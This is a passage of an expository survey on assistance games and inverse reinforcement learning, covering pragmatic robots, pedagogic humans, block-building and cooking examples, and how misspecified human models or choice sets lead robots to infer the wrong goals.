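She gives up 0.02 of her own output by making one of each, but gains 4.10 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she does this whenever theta is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. So even if a robot expects her to act like an expert working alone, she can do better by acting differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning depends on.

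A 2016 experiment also tested this on a simulated grid, where a simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time and the robot then acted alone from a random position. A human who maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A human who planned for how the robot would interpret her route visited both areas with high reward. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, planning this way led to significantly less regret. The advantage was greatest when the robot assumed a moderate beta. With beta near zero, the robot learned nothing from her route. With a very high beta, it expected the same route under many different rewards, so she could not show it which one was hers.

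### Why exact solutions are expensive

Solving an assistance game means finding the strategies for the human and the robot that together have the highest expected reward. When several players each have private information, general methods for solving a game take time that grows doubly exponentially. Assistance games are easier because the goal is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that one can replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both of them see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich".

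The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. The coordinator can choose the best next step from the current state and the robot's current belief about the goal, without remembering the history of the game.

There are still a great many rules to choose from. A rule assigns an action to every goal, so the number of options at each step is

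(number of human actions)^(number of goals) × (number of robot actions)

If each player has three actions, there are 27 options with two goals and 2,187 with six. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) measured how this growth affects computing time. They used a cooking game with two ingredients, where each player could prepare either one or do nothing. An exact method took 4.4 seconds with two possible recipes and 395 seconds with three. With four, it ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

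They then found a way to avoid trying every rule. A strategy for the robot specifies how it would respond to each thing the human might do. The human knows her own goal, so the planner can calculate her best action under each goal and ignore the rest. It then has to search only over the robot's actions. The planner solved the game in 0.16 seconds with four recipes and 0.31 seconds with six.

Adding ingredients slowed both methods far more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the old method did not finish in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. POMDPs are hard to solve even without the human's rules, and nobody expects to find a method that solves all of them efficiently.

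The coordinator also represents an agreement that real partners have not made. The best pair of strategies is what the partners could achieve if they agreed on everything before the human learned the goal, but a person who buys a kitchen robot will not have agreed on a code with it.

### Pragmatic robots and pedagogic humans

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the prior agreement with a model of how people choose. Their human is noisily rational, but she values each action by how well the whole task will go, including what the robot will do once it has drawn its conclusions. Leaving out the state and the robot's current action, which affect all three lines, the model is

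Choice: P(human action | goal, belief) ∝ exp(beta × Q(human action, belief; goal))

Interpretation: new belief(goal) ∝ P(human action | goal, belief) × belief(goal)

Value: Q(human action, belief; goal) = reward now + discount × expected Q next turn, given the new belief

The first two lines have the same form as inverse reinforcement learning, but here Q depends on the robot's new belief. That belief depends on how likely the human was to choose the action, which in turn depends on Q. To avoid this circularity, the calculation starts at the last turn, where the human's action has no later help to influence, and works backwards. At each turn it searches for human choices and robot interpretations that are consistent with each other. The robot then takes the action with the highest expected Q under its belief.

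This makes the human pedagogic and the robot pragmatic, but the human teaches only as much as helps the task. If the robot already knows the goal or couldn't use the information, the human's most informative action has no special value.

A human's choices and a robot's interpretations of them can be consistent in more than one way. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who wants either a blue object or a red one and can press a blue button or a red one. Suppose the two goals are equally likely, the right object is worth 1, and beta is 5. If the robot fetches the object that matches the button, she presses the matching button with probability 0.993. After a blue press, the robot then believes with probability 0.993 that she wants the blue object, so fetching it is correct. The figures are the same if she instead presses the red button for the blue object and the blue button for the red one,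 and the robot interprets her presses that way. The equations also allow a third solution in which the robot ignores the buttons, so she presses them at random and the robot is right to ignore them.

People would choose the matching colours without discussion. Thomas Schelling called such obvious solutions focal points. Fisac and colleagues expect robots to need some understanding of focal points, but their own equations do not provide it.

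A 2017 test of the model used a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Either partner can slice and chop, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A literal robot learns too little from this to revise its belief, and the soup never gets made. From the same behavior, a pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

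This is the same inference that leads from "some" to "not all", but it is drawn from an idle turn instead of a word. The meaning of waiting depends on the game. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen game, the human wants either soup or a sandwich. She adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich, because any ingredient of the sandwich could also go into the soup.

Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the partners would make the right one of four dishes when the robot initially considered all four equally likely.

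| Human's reliability | Human acts as if alone, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Beta 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Beta 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Beta 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

When beta is 1, the human makes so many mistakes that neither pair does much better than guessing a recipe. When beta is 5, the pedagogic and pragmatic pair succeeds more than twice as often as the other pair. It also succeeds more often than the other pair does with a human who never makes mistakes.

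Both the human and the robot differ between the table's two columns, so the table does not show which partner's change produced the gain. Malik and colleagues varied the two separately in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. A perfectly rational human who signalled always got her recipe with a pragmatic robot, and also with a literal robot that expected her to be perfectly rational. One who acted as if she were alone got it 67 to 74 percent of the time, whichever robot she had. Most of the gain in this game therefore came from changing the human's behaviour. In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' block-arranging simulations, changing the learner mattered more than changing the teacher, so which partner matters more seems to depend on the task.

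All these humans were simulated. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in 2018 with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. The participants cooked with two virtual robots, one trained on the assistance game and the other on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Each partner had two moves, and there were between two and five possible recipes. The assistance-game robot did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no detectable difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers had told them which robot expected to be taught, which could have affected their ratings, though many said they behaved in much the same way with both. Malik and colleagues describe the study as very preliminary.

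### Larger games

Most things people want help with are far more complex than a kitchen with four recipes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) handles a much larger game by giving up exact solutions. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks. Only the builder can see the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Each block that either player places or removes correctly earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

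A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because an untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next moves, and uses these predictions to search ahead, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess and Go. With a simulated builder, the assistant completed about 26 percent of each house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper completed about 3 percent and hardly saved the builder any work.

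Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how the AssistanceZero assistant responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest of them.

This success depended on a good model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained simulated builders to be nearly optimal, as people are under the noisily rational rule. One of these builders finished 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real players had finished 42 percent. It also predicted the players' individual moves badly. The model that worked best combined planning with imitation of recorded play by five people.

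Laidlaw and colleagues hold the model of the human fixed and train the assistant to respond to it, rather than solving Fisac and colleagues' equations. Their calculation therefore does not ensure that the human's choices and the assistant's interpretations agree. The assistant can learn from any signals present in the recorded play, but the model of the human does not adapt to how the assistant interprets them.

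Language assistants face a version of the same game when a request is ambiguous and they can ask a question or go ahead. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also judge exact planning infeasible, so their assistant looks only one step ahead. It asks a question when the expected improvement in the result outweighs the trouble to the user. In simulated household planning, it satisfied between 56 and 59 percent of preferences, against 44 percent for an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often calculated that a question was not worth asking.

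### Four levels in a block-building game

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) instead look for games that are easy to solve exactly. Their example is a collaborative building task with two possible shapes. The human does not mind where the shape stands or which way it faces, so her first block reveals nothing. The robot puts a second block on top of it, which is right for both shapes. The human then places a third block and the robot a fourth, each either at the side or on top.

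The two shapes are goal A, which requires both remaining blocks at the side, and goal B, which requires one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared reward and each wrong one subtracts 1.

| Reward if the goal is A | Robot places at side | Robot places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Human places at side | 2 | 0 |
| Human places on top | 0 | -2 |

| Reward if the goal is B | Robot places at side | Robot places on top |
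|---|---|---|
| Human places at side | 0 | 2 |
| Human places on top | 2 | 0 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the game with four levels of reasoning, each modeling the one before, much like the layers of the Rational Speech Acts model.

At the first level, the human tries to finish the shape without considering the robot. If her goal is A, only the side is a good place for her block. If it is B, the side and the top are equally good, and she chooses between them at random.

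At the second level, a literal robot assumes that it is working with such a human. Let b be its belief in A before she places her third block. A perfectly reliable human acting alone would place it at the side with probability 1 if she wanted A and 1/2 if she wanted B. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

The literal robot's belief can't rise above this value, because a lower beta would make her less likely to choose the side when she wanted A, and the robot would learn less from her choice. The belief can rise from a prior of 0.5 to at most 0.67, and from a prior of 0.2 to at most 0.33.

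If the robot assigns A probability p after the human places her block at the side, it expects a reward of 2p for placing its own block at the side and 2(1 − p) for placing it on top. It will choose the side only if p is above 1/2. The ceiling 2b / (1 + b) is above 1/2 only when b is above 1/3.

If b is lower than that, the human cannot get A. For example, if b is 0.2 and she places her block at the side, the robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it places its own block on top and completes B. If she places hers on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B, because nobody who wanted A would start there. It then places its block at the side, which also completes B. Assuming she is more reliable does not help, since the ceiling already assumes perfect reliability.

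The third level is a pedagogic human, who anticipates how the literal robot will react and assumes that it is noisily rational too. With b at 0.2 and the robot's beta at 1, the robot would follow a side placement with another at the side 34 percent of the time, and a top placement with another on top 12 percent of the time. She can use these probabilities and the reward tables to calculate the expected reward of each of her placements.

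| Expected reward | Human places at side | Human places on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 0.68 | -0.24 |
| She wants B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants B now has a reason to prefer the top placement. The two placements are equally good for the structure, but the top one makes the literal robot certain that the human wants B, and therefore more likely to finish B.

At the fourth level, a pragmatic robot assumes that it is working with this pedagogic human. A block at the side is now much stronger evidence for A, because she would probably have used the top if she had wanted B. The robot's belief in A rises from 0.2 to 0.31 if it assumes her beta is 1, to 0.71 if it assumes 5, and to 0.95 if it assumes 10. The belief approaches 1 as beta increases without limit. If the assumed beta is 5 or more, the robot places its own block at the side, and she gets A. The same happens from any starting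 belief above zero if she is reliable enough.

The result depends on the noise in the imagined literal robot. If the pedagogic human expected that robot always to choose its best response, she would be indifferent again when b is 0.2, because both of her placements would end in B. With the literal robot's beta at 10 instead of 1, the two placements differ in value by only about 0.0025. A human with a beta of 5 would choose between them almost at random, so seeing her block at the side would leave the pragmatic robot's belief at 0.20. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that, in general, when b is below 1/3, her beta has to grow exponentially with the literal robot's for the signal to remain clear. The pragmatic robot therefore becomes certain of the goal in one step only in the limit of a perfectly rational human. With less reliable people, its inference depends a good deal on what the modeller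 assumes about the literal robot.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that these four levels are enough to solve an assistance game of any length if two conditions hold. First, each goal must have its own signal, so no action that is best for the pedagogic human under one goal is also best under another. Second, after any signal, the partners must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal all along.

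If both conditions hold, a perfectly rational pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot play the best possible pair of strategies. The human's first action identifies the goal, and the robot then acts as a fully informed partner. No pair can do better than one in which both players know the goal, so neither could gain by changing strategy. A fifth level, in which the human reasons about the pragmatic robot, is unnecessary.

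The block-building game meets both conditions. A human who wants A signals it with the side, one who wants B signals it with the top, and either can still earn the maximum reward of 2. The office supplies game does not meet both conditions, because making one of each loses the human 0.02 of reward if theta is 0.49, and three possible actions cannot give a separate signal to every value of theta. Ana's demonstration on wet grass would also fail the second condition, because crossing the lawn as a signal loses her one point of reward.

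When the conditions hold, the strategies are cheap to compute. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an algorithm that checks the conditions and returns the signals for each goal, in time proportional to

(number of goals) × (number of human actions) × (number of robot actions)

With ten of each, there are 1,000 combinations, while a coordinator choosing among all the human's rules would have 10^11 options at each step. The algorithm still requires a measure of how well a fully informed pair would do under each goal. In a long task, computing this is also a planning problem, but an ordinary one with nothing hidden.

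Most assistance games are unlikely to be so convenient. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies partners who play a short game repeatedly. In each round the human sees a new goal and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before it responds. The paper gives efficient learning methods that, over many rounds, earn at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this limit by restricting the games they consider. They leave open what to do when one action is the best signal for two goals, so that seeing it only narrows the list of possible goals.

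The evidence comes from calculations on the block-building game, with two goals and two placements. No people took part, so the results do not show whether a person would think of using the top to signal B. The calculations also leave out actions that make little sense under either goal, such as starting a new pile far away, because these are assumed to be very unlikely.

"Corrigible" in the paper's title means that the human's next action can redirect the robot to any goal on its list, whatever the robot believed beforehand. This is narrower than the usual meaning in AI safety, where a corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. The literal robot is incorrigible in the paper's sense when its prior belief in A is below 1/3, since nothing the human does will get A built. The pragmatic robot can be redirected, but the game has no action for stopping it, and she can't direct it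 to a shape not on the list. It also responds to signals she never meant to send. If she wanted B and put her block at the side without thinking about the robot, she would get A.

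## What happens when the robot misjudges how the human acts

A robot can mistake a person who is only doing her task for one who is trying to teach it, or make the opposite mistake. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake does more harm. This matters to designers because they usually can't tell in advance whether users will adapt their behaviour to the robot.

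### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan compare four pairs, which combine a literal or pedagogic human with a literal robot, which expects her to be literal, or a pragmatic robot, which expects her to be pedagogic. In any game where both players receive the same payoff, the pairs rank as follows:

pragmatic robot with pedagogic human ≥ literal robot with pedagogic human ≥ literal robot with literal human ≥ pragmatic robot with literal human

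The proof starts with the best pair and replaces one player at a time.

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, which means that no other robot earns more with her. Replacing it with a literal robot therefore cannot raise the payoff.
2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human. The proof assumes this as part of what it means to be pedagogic. Replacing her with a literal human therefore cannot raise the payoff.
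3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot cannot raise the payoff either.

The proof allows the human to be irrational in any way, as long as her attempts to teach a literal robot don't leave the pair worse off than if she had ignored it. It makes a stronger assumption about the robot, which must have an exactly correct model of the partner it expects. The payoff can be either the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the robot's guess about her goal.

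Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, in which the human and then the robot each add a block at the side or on top, illustrates the ranking with numbers. Suppose the robot initially gives goal A a probability of 0.2, which matches how often people want A, and everyone is perfectly reliable.

| | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
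| Literal robot, pedagogic human | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal robot, literal human | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal human | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The literal robot builds B whatever the human does, so it earns the same with either human. The pragmatic robot does badly with a literal human. When she wants B, she puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot takes this as a signal for A and spoils the shape.

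The ranking alone does not settle which robot to build, because the answer depends on how many users are pedagogic. In this game, the pragmatic robot scores 0.4 more than the literal robot with a pedagogic human and 0.4 less with a literal one, so it is the better choice if more than half of its users are pedagogic. Strong inferences from small signals are especially risky when the signal points to something people rarely want. If only one person in a hundred wanted A, the pragmatic robot would score 0.02 more than the literal robot with a pedagogic human and 0.97 less with a literal one, so about 98 percent of its users would have to be pedagogic for it to be the better choice.

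### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking in 2019 on the tile-colour demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' doing and showing groups. The robots first assigned equal probability to all eight reward functions, then chose the most probable one after each demonstration. The models of the two kinds of human used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to fit these demonstrations best.

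As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, which is the situation the pragmatic robot was built for. That difference was not statistically significant, so neither robot had a detectable advantage with teachers.

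When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot did beat the literal one, so the problem lay in how real teachers differ from the model. The ranking suggested an explanation. Some people in the teaching group might have acted literally at least some of the time, which would hurt the pragmatic robot more than the literal one.

The demonstrations partly support this. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 percent of those who were teaching. In simulations where teachers followed the pedagogic model 70 percent of the time and the literal model otherwise, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

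Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person mixes literal and pedagogic moves, where alpha is the probability that a given move is pedagogic. The best value for the whole teaching group was 0.5, and even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1. This is probably because, with alpha at 0 or 1, the model gives an occasional out-of-character move almost no probability. The pragmatic robot was 97 percent accurate when every simulated teacher had an alpha of 0.5, but 90 percent accurate when each had the alpha estimated for a real participant. Differences between people seem to matter more than how pedagogic they are on average.

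Variation of this kind can't be the whole explanation. In simulation, the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot even at 90 percent, but it had no advantage with real teachers. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot handles those departures better too. Their conclusion rests on one experiment with one kind of task, so it isn't clear how widely it applies.

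### Better predictions and worse inferences

Giving the pragmatic robot a better model of people did not improve its guesses about the reward when Milli and Dragan tested this. They replaced its pedagogic model with the mixture, which fitted the teachers' moves much better.

They explain how this can happen by distinguishing prediction, which is estimating how likely each action is given a known goal, from inference, which is estimating how likely each goal is given an observed action. They use an example with two goals, three actions and nine observations to prove that the model that is better at prediction can be worse at inference.

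| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed under goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed under goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Better predictor, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worse predictor, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The better predictor matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine actions four times as probable as the other model does. Inference depends only on action 2, since actions 1 and 3 each identify the goal with certainty. If the robot initially considers the goals equally likely, the better predictor leaves it at 0.5 for each goal after action 2. The worse predictor gives goal 2 a probability of 2/3. Action 2 came from goal 2 in two of its three appearances, so the worse predictor assigns the correct goals a higher combined probability, 0.148 against 0.125. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many for the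 worse predictor, which would reverse the comparison, but its own tables give 0.148.)

The example depends on an incorrect prior, which treats goals 1 and 2 as equally common when goal 2 occurs twice as often in the data. The worse predictor's error happens to compensate for this mistake. With the right prior, the better predictor would also be better at inference.

This can't explain what went wrong with the tiles, where equal priors were correct because every participant played all eight reward functions once. But the same conflict can arise with a correct prior when both models are imperfect. The robot can infer the reward only from the small differences in how people behave under different goals. A model can get those differences wrong and still score well on prediction, because it correctly predicts things people do whatever their goal, such as hesitating or wandering.

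Designers could optimise a model of human behaviour directly for recovering people's goals. Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute, because every change to the model also changes the normaliser in Bayes' rule. They suggest putting more effort into building robots that are easy to teach, and think simpler robots may be better if people can more easily anticipate what those robots will conclude.

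### What the human can still control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to this work by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to a person's cues, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control over the result.

The block-building table supports the claim about control. A person who wants A always gets it from the pragmatic robot and never from the literal one. Someone who wants B can get it from either, but with the pragmatic robot she has to use the top. The average of 1.2 for the pragmatic robot with a literal human doesn't show this, because it is based only on what she does, not on what she could have done.

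In this game, the pragmatic robot is more responsive than the literal robot in what it believes about the human's goal, but not in where it places its block. It puts its block at the side whatever she does. Because it doesn't compensate for her choice, her block alone decides the shape, which is A if she places it at the side and B if she places it on top. The literal robot adjusts its placement to hers, so both of her options produce B.

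This reply is consistent with the ranking, because Milli and Dragan measure what people get when they behave as they actually do, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider what a person could get if she knew how the robot would interpret her. A literal human who wants B will get the wrong shape half the time until she learns to use the top. If she uses the robot every day, she may soon learn this, and the control is then worth having. If she uses it only once, or if a mistake would be serious, the average result matters more. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have not tested how quickly people learn such a code.

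### Inferring how far ahead a speaker is looking

A robot could also infer both how the person is acting and what she wants, instead of choosing between the two assumptions. Sumers and colleagues did this in their 2022 mushroom simulations, where the listener inferred the speaker's horizon, the number of patches she had in mind. A listener who assumed too long a horizon made much the same mistake as a pragmatic robot with a literal human.

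The speaker values an utterance by the reward the listener will earn after hearing it:

value of utterance = (1/H) × reward in the patch she can see + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

With H at 1, only the visible patch counts. With H at 4, three quarters of the weight is on patches she cannot see. If she only names a mushroom to pick, a literal listener has to choose at random in any later patch without it. The listener then infers her reward and horizon together:

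P(reward | utterance) ∝ sum over H of P(utterance | reward, H) × P(H) × P(reward)

He can do this because the form of her advice suggests how far ahead she is thinking. If she tells him to pick a certain mushroom, she is probably thinking about the visible patch, so he should not generalise much from that instruction. She is probably looking further ahead if she describes what a feature is worth.

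*How to talk so AI will learn* reports a 2022 experiment that tested this on people. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 tourists, choosing instructions or descriptions from menus. They knew whether each tourist would visit only the visible patch or also one or three unknown patches. They mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions otherwise. The researchers passed all 2,772 pieces of advice to several artificial listeners.

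| Listener | Average reward in other patches | Regret over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Always picking the best mushroom would earn an average of 1.75 across the possible patches. The regret column comes from another simulation, in which the listeners kept learning by trial and error. In that simulation, a learner with no advice had a regret of 12.14.

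The listener who inferred the horizon earned slightly but significantly more reward than the one who knew it, probably because participants did not perfectly follow the horizon the researchers had set. The model also predicted that speakers would exaggerate if this led to better choices, for example by saying that spots worth +1 were worth +2, but participants regularly preferred the true description.

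In the mushroom experiment, every pragmatic listener beat the literal one, even those that assumed the wrong horizon for many of the tourists. The tile results are less favourable to pragmatic interpretation, but they use a different baseline. Milli and Dragan's literal robot already draws inferences from a person's choices among actions, whereas the literal listener in the mushroom experiment does not consider why the speaker chose her words. All the mushroom guides were also trying to help, so no listener had to interpret a speaker who was ignoring him. For the listeners that knew or inferred the horizon, the researchers chose the speaker reliability that worked best on these same utterances, which may slightly overstate how well those listeners perform.

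Inferring the person's way of acting does seem to reduce the risk when her behaviour makes it clear. It is easy to tell an instruction from a description, but much harder to tell whether someone meant a particular step across a coloured tile as a lesson. This may be why the mixture model did not solve the pragmatic robot's problem.

### Options the person never considered

Even if a robot understands how a person chooses, it can misread her preferences if it is wrong about which options she was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

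They study this error using Jeon and colleagues' formula for noisily rational choices. They consider only cases where the person's choice is on the robot's list of options. If the choice is not on the list, the robot has seen something it considered impossible and can fall back on some safe behaviour. The remaining errors fall into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the best option was available to the person (A) or appears only on the robot's list (B), and the number shows how the robot's list differs from the person's.

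| Class | Robot's list compared with hers | Best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves some out | On both lists | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds some | On both lists | -0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | On both lists | -0.001 |
| B2 | Adds some | Only on the robot's | 0.23 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Only on the robot's | 2.06 |

The figures come from 2020 simulations on four grid maps with lava, with six randomly chosen pairs of lists per class on each map. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options, so it is negative when the mistake helps. The median was zero in every class because the robot's error often did not change its plan. The averages for B3 reflect a few large losses, the worst being 24.7.

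Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors in A1 and A2 cancel out on average. If the best option is on both lists, a person who chooses perfectly will pick it whichever list is hers, so swapping the lists reverses the sign of the regret without changing her choice. If each arrangement is as likely as its reverse, the average regret is zero. The same argument covers A3, where the simulated average was close to zero.

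Real mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. People overlook options, as the shopper did, so a robot that lists every physically possible option will more often include too many than too few. If she overlooked the best option, the error belongs in B2 or B3, and nothing cancels it.

In B3, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a woman has to choose between a route over four lava cells and one over five, and takes the one with four. The robot initially assigns equal probability to each lava cell being worth −1 or +1 to her, and beta is 1.

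| Routes the robot believes she could have taken | Belief that she dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| Over 4 or 5 lava cells, which is correct | 0.73 |
| Over 0, 1, 4 or 5 lava cells | 0.05 |
| Over 0, 1 or 4 lava cells | 0.01 |

In the last row, she seems to have picked the worst available route for someone who dislikes lava, so the robot concludes that she likes it. Even a robot that started out 99 percent sure she disliked lava would end up only 58 percent sure.

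Freedman and colleagues also simulated a more realistic bias, in which a person considers only routes that end at the square marked as the goal. The best route on their map avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the simulated person did not consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the safer route, and its regret was 0.67.

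They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since leaving out options she really had is part of what makes B3 so bad. In the lava example, this raises the robot's belief only from 0.01 to 0.05, which is still badly wrong. They also propose that the robot check its list with the person when her choice seems implausible. That would help more here, because learning that she had no route with fewer than four lava cells would bring the belief back to 0.73.

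### Telling preferences from mistakes

A shopper may buy a product because they like its packaging, or without noticing the packaging. Any observer who infers what people want must decide how much of their behaviour to attribute to error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of observation can settle this.

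A person can be described by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and limitations. Even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, it cannot determine her reward and planner from that behaviour alone. Any reward is compatible with her behaviour, because some planner ignores that reward and produces the behaviour anyway.

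Ana takes the gravel path round her lawn. She might be sensible and want to spare the grass, she might want to trample it but do the opposite of what she wants, or she might have no preference and walk that way regardless. Her choice fits all three explanations. Under the noisily rational rule, a beta of 1 and a preference of 1 for the path give a probability of 0.73 that she takes it. A beta of −1 and a preference of 1 for the lawn, which is −1 for the path, give the same probability because the rule multiplies the two numbers and the minus signs cancel.

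Watching Ana in new environments would not show whether she is perverse or sensible, because the two versions of her behave the same way everywhere. By contrast, an observer could watch her on a path without roses to test the earlier worry that she might be going round to look at them.

When many explanations fit a person's behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work either, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Reversing both adds only a short instruction to the program, so the person's real reward and its opposite are about equally simple. The emptiest explanations, such as that the person has no preferences and just acts that way, are among the simplest because they require little beyond a description of the behaviour.

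A reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour must also identify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Describing that bias means specifying its size, why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person may change her own after hearing an argument. From this evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable explanations are more complex than empty ones. Their results about simplicity also depend on using a programming language they consider reasonable, since one could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

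They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

The methods in the earlier sections all make such an assumption. They take beta to be positive, which means assuming that people are more likely to do what is better for them. This rules out the perverse Ana, so the argument is less damaging to these methods than it first appears. But a robot can't tell from a positive beta whether someone who says she wants avocado toast and nearly always eats cake has a weakness for cake or just says what sounds healthy. Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is more behaviour, and the robot needs some reason to trust it over her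 habits.

### How wrong the model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out mathematically how far a robot's model of human behaviour can be from the truth before the robot learns the wrong reward, assuming it has unlimited data. Their looser standard of success requires the learned reward to have the same best behaviour as the true reward, while their stricter standard requires it to rank every possible policy in the same order.

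A robot that assumes people always act optimally has no margin for error, whether it is trying to learn the best behaviour or the full ranking of behaviours. A robot that assumes people are noisily rational will learn the best behaviour from anyone who has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one, even if her mistakes follow a different pattern. To learn the full ranking, it needs her to be noisily rational, though it can have the wrong beta. With Ziebart's version of the rule, which also values randomness over a whole sequence of actions, the robot can still learn the full ranking if it has the wrong setting for that randomness, but any other error removes the guarantee.

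These results give researchers a better reason than convenience to prefer the noisily rational rule. But they hold only if the person's most frequent action is her best one. If the cake eater would be better off with toast, more data will make the robot more confident that cake is better for her.

Under all the standard models of human behavior, a robot that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward. Suppose the human chooses between 5 points now and 8 points in two steps, with a discount factor of 0.7 and a beta of 1. The later reward is worth 8 × 0.7², or 3.92, to her now, so she takes the 5 points about 75 percent of the time. If the robot knows the immediate reward is worth 5 but assumes a discount factor of 0.95, it will infer from her choices that the later reward is worth 3.92 / 0.95², or about 4.3. When both rewards are later available at the same moment, it will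 fetch her the one worth 5 instead of the one worth 8. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

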